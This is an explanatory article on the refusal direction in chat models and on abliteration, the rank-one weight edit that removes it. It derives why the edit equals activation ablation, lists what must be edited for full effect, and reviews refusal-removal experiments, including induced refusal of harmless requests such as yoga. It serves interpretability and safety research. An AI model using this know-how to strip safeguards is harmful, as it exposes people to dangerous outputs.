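# Removing the refusal direction from a model's weights: what it shows about how weights and activations correspond

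## What is the refusal direction, and why call its removal an inverse experiment?

Developers train chat models to refuse requests that could cause harm. In many of these models, refusal depends on a single direction in the space of internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 openly available chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they erased it while the models ran, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused even harmless requests. For example, one model refused a question about the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

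Anyone who has a model's weights, the learned numbers that stay fixed from one conversation to the next, can make the erasure permanent by changing them slightly. Researchers call this edit weight orthogonalization, or informally abliteration. In July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article in the publication Transformer (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Those tags probably also cover models whose safeguards were removed in other ways. The edit also bears on the basic scientific question of how a change in a model's weights corresponds to a change in its activations.

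### The residual stream and the matrices around it

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one in an embedding matrix. A stack of layers then revises that vector. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP part (a multilayer perceptron, in essence two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them), which works on one token at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it:

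x ← x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x ← x + MLP(x)

The running vector x is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself. At any depth, it equals the token's embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. It holds hundreds of numbers in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. Individual coordinates therefore have no special status, so researchers look for directions.

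The writers are the matrices whose output is added to this sum: the embedding, the output matrix of each attention part and the output matrix of each MLP. The readers are the matrices that take the stream as input. In attention, these are the query, key and value matrices, which determine which tokens attention draws from and what information it copies. In the MLP, the reader is the first matrix. At the end of the model, the unembedding reads the final vector and turns it into a score for every possible next token. The weight edit relies on the fact that if no writer produces output along a direction, that direction is absent from the stream and no reader can respond to it.

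Between the stream and its readers sits a normalization layer, which keeps the size of the vector under control. The common form today is RMSNorm, which *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced as a simplification of an older method that also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. For a vector of n numbers the formula, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it, is

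RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n)

The normalization layer divides the vector by its typical coordinate size, then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor γ. Most designs normalize only the input of each attention or MLP block, which *Transforming Rank* (2026) calls the canonical arrangement. But according to *LayerRoPE* (2026), Gemma 2 normalizes both the input and the output of every block, and OLMo 2 normalizes only the output. In both families, the block's output is multiplied by γ factors before it is added to the stream. Because these factors differ between coordinates, they can give the output a component along a direction where it had none.

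*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on Columbia University's computer science site, cautions that a change to the stream does not carry through to the end in a simple way, even though each layer adds its output to the stream. If someone adds a vector at one layer, every later layer receives a different input and responds through its nonlinear parts, so the final vector is not the old one plus the addition. The architecture therefore does not guarantee that erasing one direction will change one behaviour cleanly, and only experiments can show where it does.

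### How developers train refusal

A pretrained base model predicts the next token of ordinary text. To turn it into a chat model, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights to make the desired answers to a set of prompts more probable. Training minimizes −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt and yₜ is the token at position t of the desired answer. To teach the model to refuse, developers include harmful prompts whose desired answer is a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work, reports that when around 5% of the training examples are of this kind, the model often learns to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

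Preference optimization usually follows supervised training. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) contrasts this with conventional reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate reward model to score answers and then use those scores to train the chat model. In DPO pairs for refusal, the chosen answer declines the request and the rejected one complies. Such pairs can be hard to collect after supervised training. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports 91,642 supervised examples with harmful prompts for one 8-billion-parameter model but only 1,758 preference pairs, because the pairs had to come from the model's own answers and it never complied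 with most harmful prompts.

The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, so the whole sequence can be examined. For the reasoning variant, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 90,000 safety prompts among 2.27 million supervised examples at the 7-billion-parameter size, and about 12,000 among 200,000 preference pairs. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter models gave unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests. The rate was 39.0% for the base model and 8.9% for the reasoning variant after supervised tuning. Preference optimization raised the rate, and the final model's rate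 was 7.6%. For the variant without reasoning, the rate fell from 39.0% to 3.0% and ended at 3.9%.

In this family, then, the supervised stage accounted for nearly all of the change. The base model assisted 39.0% of the time, but it did not necessarily refuse the other 61%, because a base model can also fail to assist by rambling or changing the subject.

### Measuring the direction and editing activations

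To find the refusal direction, a researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the residual stream at the same place each time, and averages within each set. The difference in means is

d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The vector d runs from the centre of the harmless activations to the centre of the harmful ones, and its length is the distance between the two centres. Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector, the refusal direction r = d/‖d‖.

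How much of r does a given activation x contain? The answer is its projection onto r. The dot product rᵀx is a single number, the amount of x that lies along r, and multiplying r by that number gives the component itself:

component of x along r = r(rᵀx)

In a toy stream with two coordinates, let d = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). For an activation x = (2, 1), the dot product with r is 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2, so the component along r is 2r = (1.2, 1.6).

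Directional ablation subtracts that component:

x′ = x − r(rᵀx)

In the toy case, x′ = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to r. Arditi and colleagues apply the operation at every layer and every token, so the model's residual stream never has a component along r. The amount removed depends on the activation, and an activation with no component along r does not change.

Activation addition pushes the other way, by adding the whole difference in means at one layer:

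x′ = x + d

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, moving the toy activation to (5, 5). On a harmless prompt, this moves the residual stream towards the average for harmful prompts, and the model refuses. Ablation tests whether r is necessary for refusal, while addition tests whether r is enough to cause it.

The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does. Arditi and colleagues computed many candidates and kept the one with the most suitable effect on behaviour. They acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no meaning that is easy to put into words. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two operations but does not treat them as proof that a single direction mediates refusal, and it computes a separate direction for each category of prompt.

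### Describing a change to the weights

Training leaves its own trace in the weights. For any matrix in the model, the weight difference is

ΔW = W(trained) − W(before training)

Suppose a toy writer starts as the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which passes its input through unchanged, and ends training with rows (4, 3) and (4, 5). Then ΔW has rows (3, 3) and (4, 4). It turns an input (a, b) into (3a + 3b, 4a + 4b), which is (a + b) times (3, 4), so its output always lies along (3, 4). Such a matrix is a column times a row, here the column (3, 4) times the row (1, 1), and its rank is one.

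Rank counts the independent directions in which a matrix can produce output. The singular value decomposition makes the idea finer by splitting any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each left singular vector u is a unit vector giving an output direction, and its paired right singular vector v is the input direction that produces that output. The singular value σ is the piece's strength. The u's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. The example has one piece, with u = (0.6, 0.8), v ≈ (0.71, 0.71) and σ ≈ 7.07.

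If the last entry of ΔW changes from 4 to 5, the rank rises to two, but the singular values are about 7.67 and 0.39, so one direction still dominates. Real weight differences are more like this than like the rank-one case, because training rarely leaves any singular value at exactly zero. Researchers therefore have to ask how dominant the largest singular components are. If a matrix writes to the residual stream, its left singular vectors are directions in that stream and can be compared directly with r.

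### Running safety training backwards

In safety training, the examples change the weights, the new weights produce different activations on harmful prompts, and those activations lead to a refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) conjectures that if most refusals in the training data open with the same words, the training signal pushes activations in much the same direction each time, and these pushes may help to form the refusal direction r. Weight orthogonalization is an inverse experiment in the sense that researchers start with a direction measured in activations and work back to a change in the weights that keeps it from appearing. They then check whether the model still refuses.

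"Inverse" refers to the order of the steps. The edit need not restore the model as it was before safety training. In the toy writer, training added output only along r = (0.6, 0.8), which is the most favourable case for restoring the original matrix. Removing everything that the trained matrix writes along r still leaves a different matrix, with rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), because the edit also deletes what the original matrix wrote along r.

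A change to a model's weights can reproduce a change to its activations. Arditi and colleagues state that orthogonalizing every matrix that writes to the residual stream with respect to a direction is equivalent to ablating that direction from the activations. The argument is algebraic and does not depend on the direction's connection to refusal, so it would work equally well for a direction picked at random.

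The other claim, that safety training stored refusal along r, is empirical, and a successful edit does not establish it. Pretraining might already have given the model a direction that separates harmful from harmless text. Safety training might then have barely changed the matrices that write to the residual stream, and instead changed later matrices that read from it so that the model refuses when that direction is active. Erasing r would then remove refusal just as thoroughly, even though ΔW for the writing matrices would have only a small component along r.

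Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) give some evidence on this point in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse, using three methods: supervised tuning, supervised tuning with written-out reasoning, and a form of preference optimization. In all three models, each method moved the difference-in-means direction away from the base model's and from those produced by the other methods. The reasoning-based method's direction was furthest from the rest. Nguyen and colleagues attribute these shifts to the method as well as the data, but their preference runs used a smaller dataset that was built differently, which weakens that part of the comparison. Comparing against the base model also only makes sense if it already has such a direction, and they interpret the effects they found in early layers as a sign that models learn concepts of harm during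 pretraining. If they are right, safety training reshaped and used something that was partly there already, and we cannot tell from r alone how much of it training added.

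## Why is the weight edit the same operation as the activation edit?

Directional ablation changes the residual stream every time a model runs, while weight orthogonalization changes the weight matrices once, after which the model runs as usual. Arditi and colleagues prove in an appendix that the two produce the same result. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but it relies on architectural features that some newer models lack.

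### The derivation

Take one writer, a matrix W with d rows, where d is the number of coordinates in the residual stream. Let t be the input to this matrix, for example the hidden values inside an MLP. If the stream holds x before the write, it holds x + Wt afterwards. Directional ablation then subtracts the component along r:

(x + Wt) − r rᵀ(x + Wt) = (x − r rᵀx) + (W − r rᵀW)t

The right-hand side contains the same terms in a different grouping. Its first bracket is the old stream without its component along r. If ablation already cleaned the stream after every earlier write, then rᵀx = 0 and this bracket is just x. The result is

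x + W′t, where W′ = W − r rᵀW

Writing with W and then cleaning the stream therefore gives the same vector as writing with W′ and not cleaning anything.

The formula for W′ applies the ablation formula from the previous section to each column of W instead of to an activation, removing the column's component along r. Each column is a vector that the matrix adds to the stream in proportion to one of the matrix's inputs. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) points out that in an MLP, each column belongs to one neuron, whose activation sets how much of the column the MLP adds.

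The argument so far covers a single write and assumes that the stream already had no component along r. To extend it to a whole model, we can compare two copies processing the same text. Copy A has the original weights, and a researcher ablates r after every write. Copy B has the edited weights and runs without intervention.

Each token's initial vector comes from the embedding matrix. Copy A looks up the original embedding e, and ablation turns it into e − r(rᵀe). Copy B's edited embedding matrix already contains that vector, so the two streams start equal, with no component along r.

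Suppose that the streams are equal for every token just before some attention or MLP block. The block has the same readers in both copies and they receive the same inputs, so it computes the same t, however nonlinear the computation is. Copy A writes Wt and then removes the component along r, while copy B writes W′t. By the algebra above, the streams are equal again and still have no component along r. The same argument applies to each later block, so the unembedding receives identical vectors and the two copies give every possible next token the same probability, apart from rounding errors.

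Because of this, Arditi and colleagues could treat the refusal rates they measured under directional ablation as the refusal rates of the edited model.

Weight changes and activation changes usually match less closely than this. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) compares fine-tuning an MLP with steering, which means changing activations while the model runs. It shows a match only to first order, that is, for changes small enough that their squares are negligible. It also describes an obstacle that remains even in a simplified layer with output x + WF(x), where F(x) stands for the MLP's hidden values. Fine-tuning W changes only the second term, while a linear edit to the layer's output changes both, so in general neither can reproduce the other's effect. Directional ablation avoids this obstacle because x no longer contains the component that the edit would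 remove, so the edit leaves the first term unchanged.

### A worked example

Let the stream have three coordinates and the writer two inputs. Take r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let W have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The amount that each input contributes along r is

rᵀW = 0.6·(1, 0) + 0.8·(0, 1) + 0·(1, 1) = (0.6, 0.8)

Multiplying the column r by this row gives the matrix to subtract, with rows (0.36, 0.48), (0.48, 0.64) and (0, 0). The edited matrix W′ therefore has the rows

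(0.64, −0.48)

(−0.48, 0.36)

(1, 1)

The last row is unchanged because r's third coordinate is 0. The first entry of rᵀW′ is 0.6·0.64 − 0.8·0.48 = 0, and the second is −0.6·0.48 + 0.8·0.36 = 0, so both columns of W′ are orthogonal to r. Every output of W′ is a combination of these columns, so no input can produce an output with a component along r.

For the input (1, 0), the original matrix writes (1, 0, 1), whose component along r is 0.6. Ablation subtracts 0.6r = (0.36, 0.48, 0), leaving (0.64, −0.48, 1). The edited matrix writes the same vector directly.

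### Embeddings and biases

The embedding matrix also writes to the residual stream, so it has to be edited along with the matrices in the layers. Suppose someone edits all of those matrices but leaves the embedding matrix alone. A token whose embedding is (1, 1, 0) then starts with a component of 1.4 along r. Later blocks can't write along r, so they can't cancel this component. It stays in the stream up to the last layer and can affect everything that reads from the stream on the way, whereas directional ablation would have removed it at the start. The position vectors that some older models add to the embeddings to mark each token's place in the text need the same edit.

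Some blocks also have an output bias, a fixed vector that they add after the matrix multiplication for every input. If 64 blocks each have a bias with a component of 0.1 along r, the biases alone add 6.4 along r to the stream by the last block. Arditi and colleagues therefore edit the token embeddings, position embeddings and output biases as well as the output matrices of attention and the MLPs.

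The two edits can differ slightly in models that use a single matrix as both embedding and unembedding. The last normalization layer multiplies the coordinates of the final vector by unequal factors, which can reintroduce a component along r just before the unembedding. This component affects the logits under directional ablation, which leaves the unembedding unchanged, but not under the weight edit, which removes r from the shared matrix.

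### How large is the change?

The edit subtracts r(rᵀW) from each matrix W. This is a column, r, times a row, rᵀW, so the change has rank one. In the example, the column is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the row is (0.6, 0.8).

The edit changes two matrices per layer plus the embedding. That makes 37 matrices in the 18-layer Gemma 2B, the shallowest model that Arditi and colleagues studied, 65 in the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, and 161 in the models with 80 layers. The change to each matrix is the column r times a row that differs from matrix to matrix. Placing all these matrices side by side gives one wide matrix whose change is also rank one, so the usual name "rank-one edit" is accurate for the whole model too.

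ROME, a well-known method for changing facts in a model, makes a narrower rank-one edit. According to *Scalpel and Brush*, it replaces a fact by adding a column times a row to a single matrix in the MLP of a middle layer. This changes what that matrix writes for certain inputs, whereas weight orthogonalization stops every matrix that writes to the residual stream from writing along the refusal direction, for any input.

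To see how much of a matrix the edit removes, we can use a common measure of its size, the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squares of all its entries. The part along r is the squared length of rᵀW. In the example this is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 out of a total of 4, or a quarter. For any set of d perpendicular directions that spans the stream, the shares add up to 1, so the average share is 1/d. This is a third for the toy stream, which has three coordinates, and about 0.024% for Llama-7B, which has 4,096. Removing a share of 1/4,096 changes the matrix by 1/64 of its Frobenius norm, or about 1.6%.

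These averages describe a typical direction, which the refusal direction may not be, so its actual share has to be measured. Even a small change to the weights could change behaviour a lot, since the components that read the residual stream may be very sensitive to what lies along r.

### Rescaling after the write

The derivation assumes that the edit covers every component that writes to the residual stream, that the model adds all component outputs into that single stream, and that nothing rescales individual coordinates between a component's output and the stream.

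Models that normalize the output of a block violate the assumption about rescaling. In OLMo 2, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the attention step is

h = x + RMSNorm(Attention(x))

and the MLP step has the same form. The division inside RMSNorm is harmless here, because dividing all coordinates by the same number cannot create a component along r. The learned factors γ, together called the gain, can create one.

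Suppose a gain of (2, 1, 1) follows the write in the example, and ignore the common division at first. For the input (1, 0), the edited matrix writes (0.64, −0.48, 1), which has no component along r. The gain turns this into (1.28, −0.48, 1), whose component along r is 0.6·1.28 − 0.8·0.48 = 0.384. Without the edit, the gain would turn the output (1, 0, 1) into (2, 0, 1), whose component along r is 1.2. So about a third of the component is present after the gain despite the edit. With the common division included, the two components are about 0.52 and 1.47, and the proportion is still about a third.

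Directional ablation avoids this problem because it acts on the residual stream after the addition and removes the whole component along the refusal direction, regardless of the earlier gain. In such a model the two interventions are different operations, so results for one may not hold for the other.

The leak is zero for every possible output only if the gain is equal on all coordinates where r is not zero. In the toy case, a gain of (2, 2, 1) meets this condition. It gives (1.28, −0.96, 1), whose component along r is zero. A direction measured in a real model is likely to have some weight on nearly every coordinate, so the gain would have to be nearly constant. The gain γ is constant at the start of pretraining, but training it breaks the equivalence. *Peri-LN* (2025), which studies this placement of normalization layers, gives 1 as the starting value of γ and includes a variant in which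 γ stays there.

Gemma 3 also normalizes block outputs, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025). *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) adds Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.1, and gives this leak as one possible reason the edit works less well on some models. The older layer normalization would leak in two more ways in the same position, because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned shift (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the formula). The shift acts like an output bias that the edit missed.

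The two interventions are also equivalent in the more common arrangement, which normalizes only the input of each block. The gain then rescales only the copy of the stream that the block reads. This rescaled copy may have a component along r, but that component is the same under both interventions, and the copy contains no information about the component they removed from the stream.

### Cleaning the stream only between layers

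The position of the activation edit also matters. Arditi and colleagues ablate the refusal direction from the residual stream at the start of every layer and again between attention and the MLP. Ablating it once per layer, at the boundary, would be simpler. Adila and colleagues recommend this position for steering in general, because an edit there affects both the MLP's output and everything the stream already carried.

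Removing the component along r only at layer boundaries is simpler, but it differs from the weight edit. Suppose the stream enters a layer with no component along r, and attention writes (1, 0, 1). The MLP in the same layer then reads a stream with a component of 0.6 along r. Suppose it adds 0.6 to the third coordinate as a result. The projection at the boundary removes the component along r, but r's third coordinate is zero, so the 0.6 that the MLP added stays. If the weights that write to the stream had been edited, the MLP would never have read a component along r. The weight edit therefore matches ablation applied after every write, and ablation only at layer boundaries is weaker than both.

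### Experts and parallel streams

Many large models replace the MLP in each layer with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller MLPs from which a router selects a few for each token. The layer adds a weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs to the residual stream. Some designs also have shared experts, which process every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token.

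The same algebra applies to a mixture-of-experts model. The router multiplies each selected expert's output by a single number, so if none of those outputs has a component along r, their weighted sum doesn't either. But there are more matrices to edit, because every expert has its own output matrix. If the edit misses an expert, that expert will still write r into the residual stream, though only for the tokens that the router sends to it.

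Other designs give up the single running sum. Hyper-connections, which DeepSeek-V4 uses in a constrained form, keep several residual streams in parallel for each token. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, introduced the constrained form and give four as a typical number of streams. If the rows of a matrix X hold the streams, the update in DeepSeek-V4 is

X ← BX + C·F(AX)

Here A combines the streams into one input for the block F, C distributes the block's output over the streams, and B mixes the old streams with one another. With four streams, B is a 4×4 matrix that acts on whole streams, not on the coordinates within a stream.

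The argument still holds when streams are mixed, because if no stream or block output has a component along r, no mixture of them has one. For example, the streams (0.8, −0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are both perpendicular to r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Mixing them in the proportions 0.7 and 0.3 gives (0.56, −0.42, 0.3), which is also perpendicular to r, since 0.6·0.56 − 0.8·0.42 = 0. The proportions can change from token to token, as they do in DeepSeek-V4, without affecting this. A matrix that mixed coordinates within a stream could introduce a component along r.

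*Attention Residuals*, a design that *Depth Memory* (2026) builds on, gives each layer a weighted sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The coefficients in this sum are single numbers too, but the model computes them from the earlier outputs, so removing r from an output can change its coefficient. To match the weight edit, directional ablation has to remove r from each output before the model computes the coefficients. Removing r only from the finished sum would keep the coefficients computed from the unedited outputs and give a different result. The same applies to hyper-connections, because the model computes A, B and C from the streams.

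The equivalence therefore also holds for these designs, but finding r requires new decisions. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and do not transfer directly to models with several. If a model has four streams, for instance, a researcher has to decide whether to measure the difference in means in each stream or in the combined input to a block.

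Editing only some of the writers is not equivalent to directional ablation in any of these architectures, because the remaining writers can still supply the direction. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) tests edits on a 320-billion-parameter model that has both experts and parallel streams. Editing any single group of writers removed little refusal, but editing all the groups together removed much more.

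### The equivalence holds for every direction

The derivation used only the fact that r has length 1, so the match holds for any direction and is not evidence of where training stored refusal. Suppose the example matrix W is the result of pretraining. In one case, safety training leaves W unchanged and changes only the readers. In a second case, it adds the column r times the row (2, 0) to W, which puts a strong new output along r into this writer. The trained matrix then has the rows (2.2, 0), (1.6, 1) and (1, 1). Orthogonalizing it gives (0.64, −0.48), (−0.48, 0.36) and (1, 1), the same W′ as in the first case, because the edit deletes whatever training added along r.

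If refusal disappears after the edit, that is behavioral evidence, and it shows that refusal needs something that lies along r. It is much weaker evidence about where refusal is located. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) showed this for truthfulness. It started from an earlier method that picks the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose activations best distinguish true from false answers (heads are the units that work in parallel inside each attention layer). Adding a difference in means at those heads made the model more truthful, and doing so at random heads worked far less well. This looked like good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

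Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. The edits were rank-one changes to the attention output matrices, which they rewrote as activation edits much as in the derivation above. With the best edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the results of training the output matrices of the whole model. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five were just as effective on their own, and none of the five stood out in the original selection. The earlier gap between chosen and random heads had come from how the edits were constructed.

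ROME's inventors used a tracing method to locate facts in a model. Similarly, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that where this method locates a fact is unrelated to where an edit to that fact succeeds.

Neither result concerns refusal, and the edit removes a direction from every writer without selecting a location, which is a different test from adding something at a few heads. But the same caution applies to inferences about training. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, make the general point that two models can behave alike without computing alike. An edited model may therefore behave like the model from before safety training but not compute like it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, makes a related point about refusal, that the success of the edit shows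 how easily someone can remove refusal but not which information in the model the decision to refuse was based on. To find out what safety training changed, researchers have to compare the weights from before and after it.

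## How much refusal does the edit remove, and is one direction enough?

The weight edit matches directional ablation for any direction, so we cannot use the algebra to predict how much refusal either removes. Researchers have to measure this in experiments, and their results vary with the model, the system prompt and the method of counting refusals.

### The founding experiments

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The developers of the Gemma and Llama models had used preference optimization, and those of the Qwen and Yi models had used fine-tuning. To test whether refusal depends on r, the researchers ablated it and gave each model the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set with ten categories such as malware, fraud and disinformation. They had not used any of these requests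 to compute r. The unmodified models refused nearly all of the requests, but largely stopped refusing when r was ablated. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%.

The researchers also tested whether r is enough to cause refusal. When they added r to the models' activations on 100 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse those too.

A direction can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If refusal required both r and some other signal, ablating r would stop refusal, but adding r on a harmless prompt would not cause it. If a model had two separate routes to refusal and only one depended on r, adding r would cause refusal, but ablating it would leave the other route working. Because r passed both tests, Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction mediates refusal in these models.

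An adversarial suffix is a string of apparent nonsense, found by automated search, that makes a model comply when appended to a harmful request. In an unedited Qwen 1.8B, activations on 128 harmful requests aligned strongly with the refusal direction r, and they still did when a random string of the same length followed the request. With the adversarial suffix, alignment dropped to about the level of harmless requests. So activations also align less with r when something other than ablation stops the refusal, although this analysis covers only one model and one suffix.

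### What counts as a refusal?

The 1% refusal rate for Llama 3 8B is the share of answers that contained any of 12 refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues also had Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, label each answer safe or unsafe. Ablation reduced the share labeled safe from 97% to 15%. At least 14% of the answers under ablation were therefore labeled safe even though they contained no refusal phrase.

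Some of their examples show how this happens. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama 3 70B explained that the Earth is round. An edited Gemma 7B answered a request for a dangerous recipe with a harmless mixture of household ingredients. In an example of the opposite mismatch, an edited Qwen 72B wrote that it could not help with illegal activities and then outlined the illegal activity.

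Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on harmful answers reduced the share of safe answers to 8%, compared with 15% under ablation. With about 100 prompts, the seven-point gap could be chance, so it is weak evidence that fine-tuning removes something ablation misses.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports how common such mismatches are in models that have lost refusal through fine-tuning. The researchers scored 91,090 answers to harmful prompts with both a list of refusal patterns and a later version of Llama Guard. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 answers, or about 11%. In 92% of these disagreements, the answer matched no refusal pattern but Llama Guard rated it safe. The researchers therefore never infer the refusal rate by subtracting the share of unsafe answers from 100%.

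Methods of measuring refusal disagree more on edited models. Young compared phrase counts with WildGuard, another judge model, on 42 edited models. When he counted phrases only in the first 100 tokens of each answer, the two methods gave almost the same average refusal rate, but their rates for individual models differed by an average of seven percentage points, in either direction. Over answers of up to 512 tokens, phrase counting found 8.4 percentage points more refusal. This was mainly because refusal phrases also appear late in long answers, for example in disclaimers, and WildGuard labels many of those answers as compliance.

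Young also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa between phrase counts and WildGuard was 0.73 for the unedited models and 0.39 for the edited ones. Kappa between WildGuard and a second judge model was 0.82, but two judges can make the same mistakes. Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so the study doesn't show which count is right.

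An answer that does not refuse may still be useless to someone who wants to cause harm. In Young's larger models, a separate classifier detected harmful content in about three quarters of the answers that WildGuard did not label as refusals.

### What a system prompt brings back

Arditi and colleagues also tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, using a classifier to check whether each answer carried out the request. They tested each model with and without its default system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation. The table gives the percentage of requests carried out.

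| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models and a very large one to the Llama 2 models, which seems to be mostly because Llama 2 responds more strongly to system prompts. The prompts' wording also differs. Llama 2's is an instruction to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's is only "You are a helpful assistant." But when Arditi and colleagues gave Llama 2's prompt to two edited Qwen models, the share of requests they carried out fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% and from 84.3% to 78.0%. Arditi and colleagues then tried 12 different system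 prompts on both 7-billion-parameter models. The edited Llama 2 carried out 30.0% of requests on average, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points between prompts, while the edited Qwen averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

This result limits the claim that refusal needs r. An edited Llama 2 model cannot write along r, so any refusal that its system prompt restores must work some other way. The model may be following an instruction not to help, which it could do without the mechanism that makes it refuse by default. The prompts used to compute r had no system prompt, so r may describe only default refusal.

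Restoring refusal with a system prompt gives little protection, since anyone who can edit the weights can also leave out the prompt. But the prompt does affect how often an edited model refuses, so any report of its refusal rate needs to include the system prompt used.

### Replications and random directions

Removing any direction might reduce refusal simply by disturbing the model, so ablating a random direction is a useful control. Lee and colleagues ran this control in October 2026 while checking their own methods on what appear to be four chat models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused 92% to 99% of harmful prompts. Ablating r at every layer reduced this to between 2% and 6%, while ablating a random direction left the rate unchanged. The prompts used to estimate r were separate from those used to test it. Lee and colleagues counted only coherent refusals,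 so broken text could in principle lower the rate too, but if ablation itself caused that damage, ablating a random direction would be expected to lower the rate as well.

An overlapping team found weaker effects a few months earlier. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, ablated several directions in six chat models and measured refusal on 100 harmful requests. They called a decrease detectable if the 95% confidence interval after ablation lay entirely below the one before. At least one direction produced such a decrease in four of the six models, but the difference in means did so in only three:

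- in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 86% to 68%
- in Mistral 7B v0.2, from 31% to 13%
- in SOLAR 10.7B, from 22% to 6%

In Gemma 2 9B, which refused 96% of the requests, it removed only four points. Random directions had almost no effect in any model.

This experiment is a weaker test of the original claim for two reasons. It ablated each direction at only one layer, so later layers could write the direction back into the stream. In the replication by overlapping authors, ablation in only the final layer also eliminated refusal, which fits this explanation because no later layer could restore the direction. Several of the six models also refused too few requests before ablation for a large decrease to be possible. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 14% of the requests, but in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* it refused 92% to 96% of prompts from the same collection. The two studies must have presented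 the prompts or scored the answers differently.

*SKIN-DEEP* shows that the most effective direction can differ from model to model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference in means had no effect at that layer, but the direction along which activations varied most reduced refusal.

### Older and newer releases

Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers may since have changed how they train refusal. Young compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of models. He edited every model with several methods that remove one or a few estimated directions. He then measured remaining refusal, the share of harmful prompts that a model still refuses after an edit, on 972 prompts not used in the editing. The table's first two columns of figures show the percentage of prompts refused by the older and the newer model. The last column shows the change in remaining refusal from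 older to newer, in percentage points, averaged over the direction-based methods.

| Pair | Before editing | After the difference-in-means edit | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 3.8 27B | 76.8, 89.9 | 47.4, 74.3 | +10.7 |
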